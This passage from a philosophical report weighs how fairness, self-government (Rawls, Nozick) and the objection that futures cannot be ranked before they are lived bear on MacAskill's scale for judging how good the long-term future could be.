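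That hope is reasonable for choices made today, when nobody knows what the ideal looks like. But the two approaches could later lead to different choices. A permanent division of the galaxies might bring peace and large gains to everyone while closing off the best uses of space. A reformer might accept this, while someone aiming at the best future would hold out for a temporary agreement. Fair procedures will need to settle disagreements like this, and the scale can help only if people have some idea of what they would be giving up.

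### Fairness and self-government

So far, this report has treated fairness only as a way to reach good outcomes. MacAskill sets aside the question of whether a great future requires a just or legitimate process for its own sake. If it does, we could account for that in several ways.

Fairness could be one of the things that make a future good. People can still rank futures by treating a galaxy settled by agreement and an identical galaxy settled by conquest as different outcomes. But fair futures wouldn't necessarily score well, because their scores would depend on how fairness combines with other goods. On a linear view, a fixed bonus for fairness would be negligible next to twenty billion galaxies. On a bounded view where a fair process provided half of all possible value, a fair future that achieved a tenth of the other half would be worth 0.55, enough to count as mostly-great. Fairness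 could also multiply the value of everything else. If an unfair beginning halved the value of all that followed, a fair future that used resources a tenth as well as possible would be worth 0.1, while a tyrant who used them perfectly would achieve 0.5.

Fairness could instead limit what people may do to bring about good outcomes. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that just principles are those people would choose if they didn't know their place in society or their own idea of a good life. He thought they would refuse to let society pursue one standard of human excellence at the expense of equal liberty, because they might turn out not to share it. Someone who agrees with Rawls could accept that a fair pluralistic future is worth only 0.01 on the correct view, and still think it wrong to impose a better one. They would regret the loss, but they wouldn't think it gave anyone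 the authority to overrule the others.

Robert Nozick's "framework for utopia", in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), challenges the use of a single score more directly. He thought people differ too much for one kind of community to be best for all of them, so he proposed a framework in which people can found whatever communities they like and anyone can leave. If he was right, we should judge the framework by whether people are free to look for the life that suits them, and it makes little sense to score the whole against one best world. The closest equivalent to "most of the achievable value" would be how well each group does by its own standards.

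Nozick's framework closely resembles a fair pluralistic future, and it has the same gaps. The right to leave protects only those who can leave, so it does little for a digital mind that its owner can switch off, or for a being designed never to want to go. It also gives nothing to people who might have existed if others had used the resources differently. Anyone who thinks such beings matter needs some way to compare whole futures, even if they would never use it to justify coercion.

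### Can anyone rank futures before people live them?

A deeper objection is that futures can't be ranked before people have lived them. The Cosmos Institute, an academy for technologists who want AI to serve human flourishing, makes this objection in *Optimization and its Discontents*, its reply to the Saturation View. It argues that people work out what is worth caring about by living and arguing, and that their conclusions have standing because they survived the argument. The reply draws on Humboldt, who thought that people develop their powers only by living in varied situations, and on John Stuart Mill, who thought that "experiments in living" teach people which lives are worth leading. It also draws on Karl Popper's argument that nobody can anticipate today what people will learn only tomorrow. On this view, a philosopher who builds a map of possible experiences and adjusts it to fit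 his own intuitions is only contributing one more opinion.

If the objection is that nobody today knows enough to rank futures, MacAskill largely agrees. He thinks people should act as if they have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. His scale also uses the probabilities that someone much better informed than anyone alive would assign. On this reading, the objection is a reason to distrust every estimate, including the 5–10%, and to let people try many ways of living, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to estimate.

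The claim could also be that lives and arguments create values instead of discovering them. Then even a perfectly informed observer couldn't rank futures beforehand, because there would be nothing yet to know. This view rejects the question itself, but it is hard to hold consistently. The Cosmos Institute's own essay begins by comparing a future full of varied lives with one full of copies of a single excellent life, and it presents the first as better before anyone has lived in either. It also accepts that some futures are much better than others. And if surviving free argument is what makes a conclusion right, a society that argued freely and then chose to keep contented digital servants could not have made a mistake.

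A more moderate position is that people can rank some futures but not others. Past societies that prized honour and warrior virtues would have ranked today's world very low, and it isn't obvious that there is a neutral way to weigh their values against ours. But almost everyone can rank a world of universal torture below a world of free and happy people. The scale assumes a complete ranking, but as Moorhouse and MacAskill note, the philosopher Erik Carlson has shown that some incomplete rankings still allow measurement. A person with an incomplete ranking might be able to say only that a future is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 of the best. They couldn't say whether it is mostly-great, but they could still say it is better than a future worth at most 0.1.
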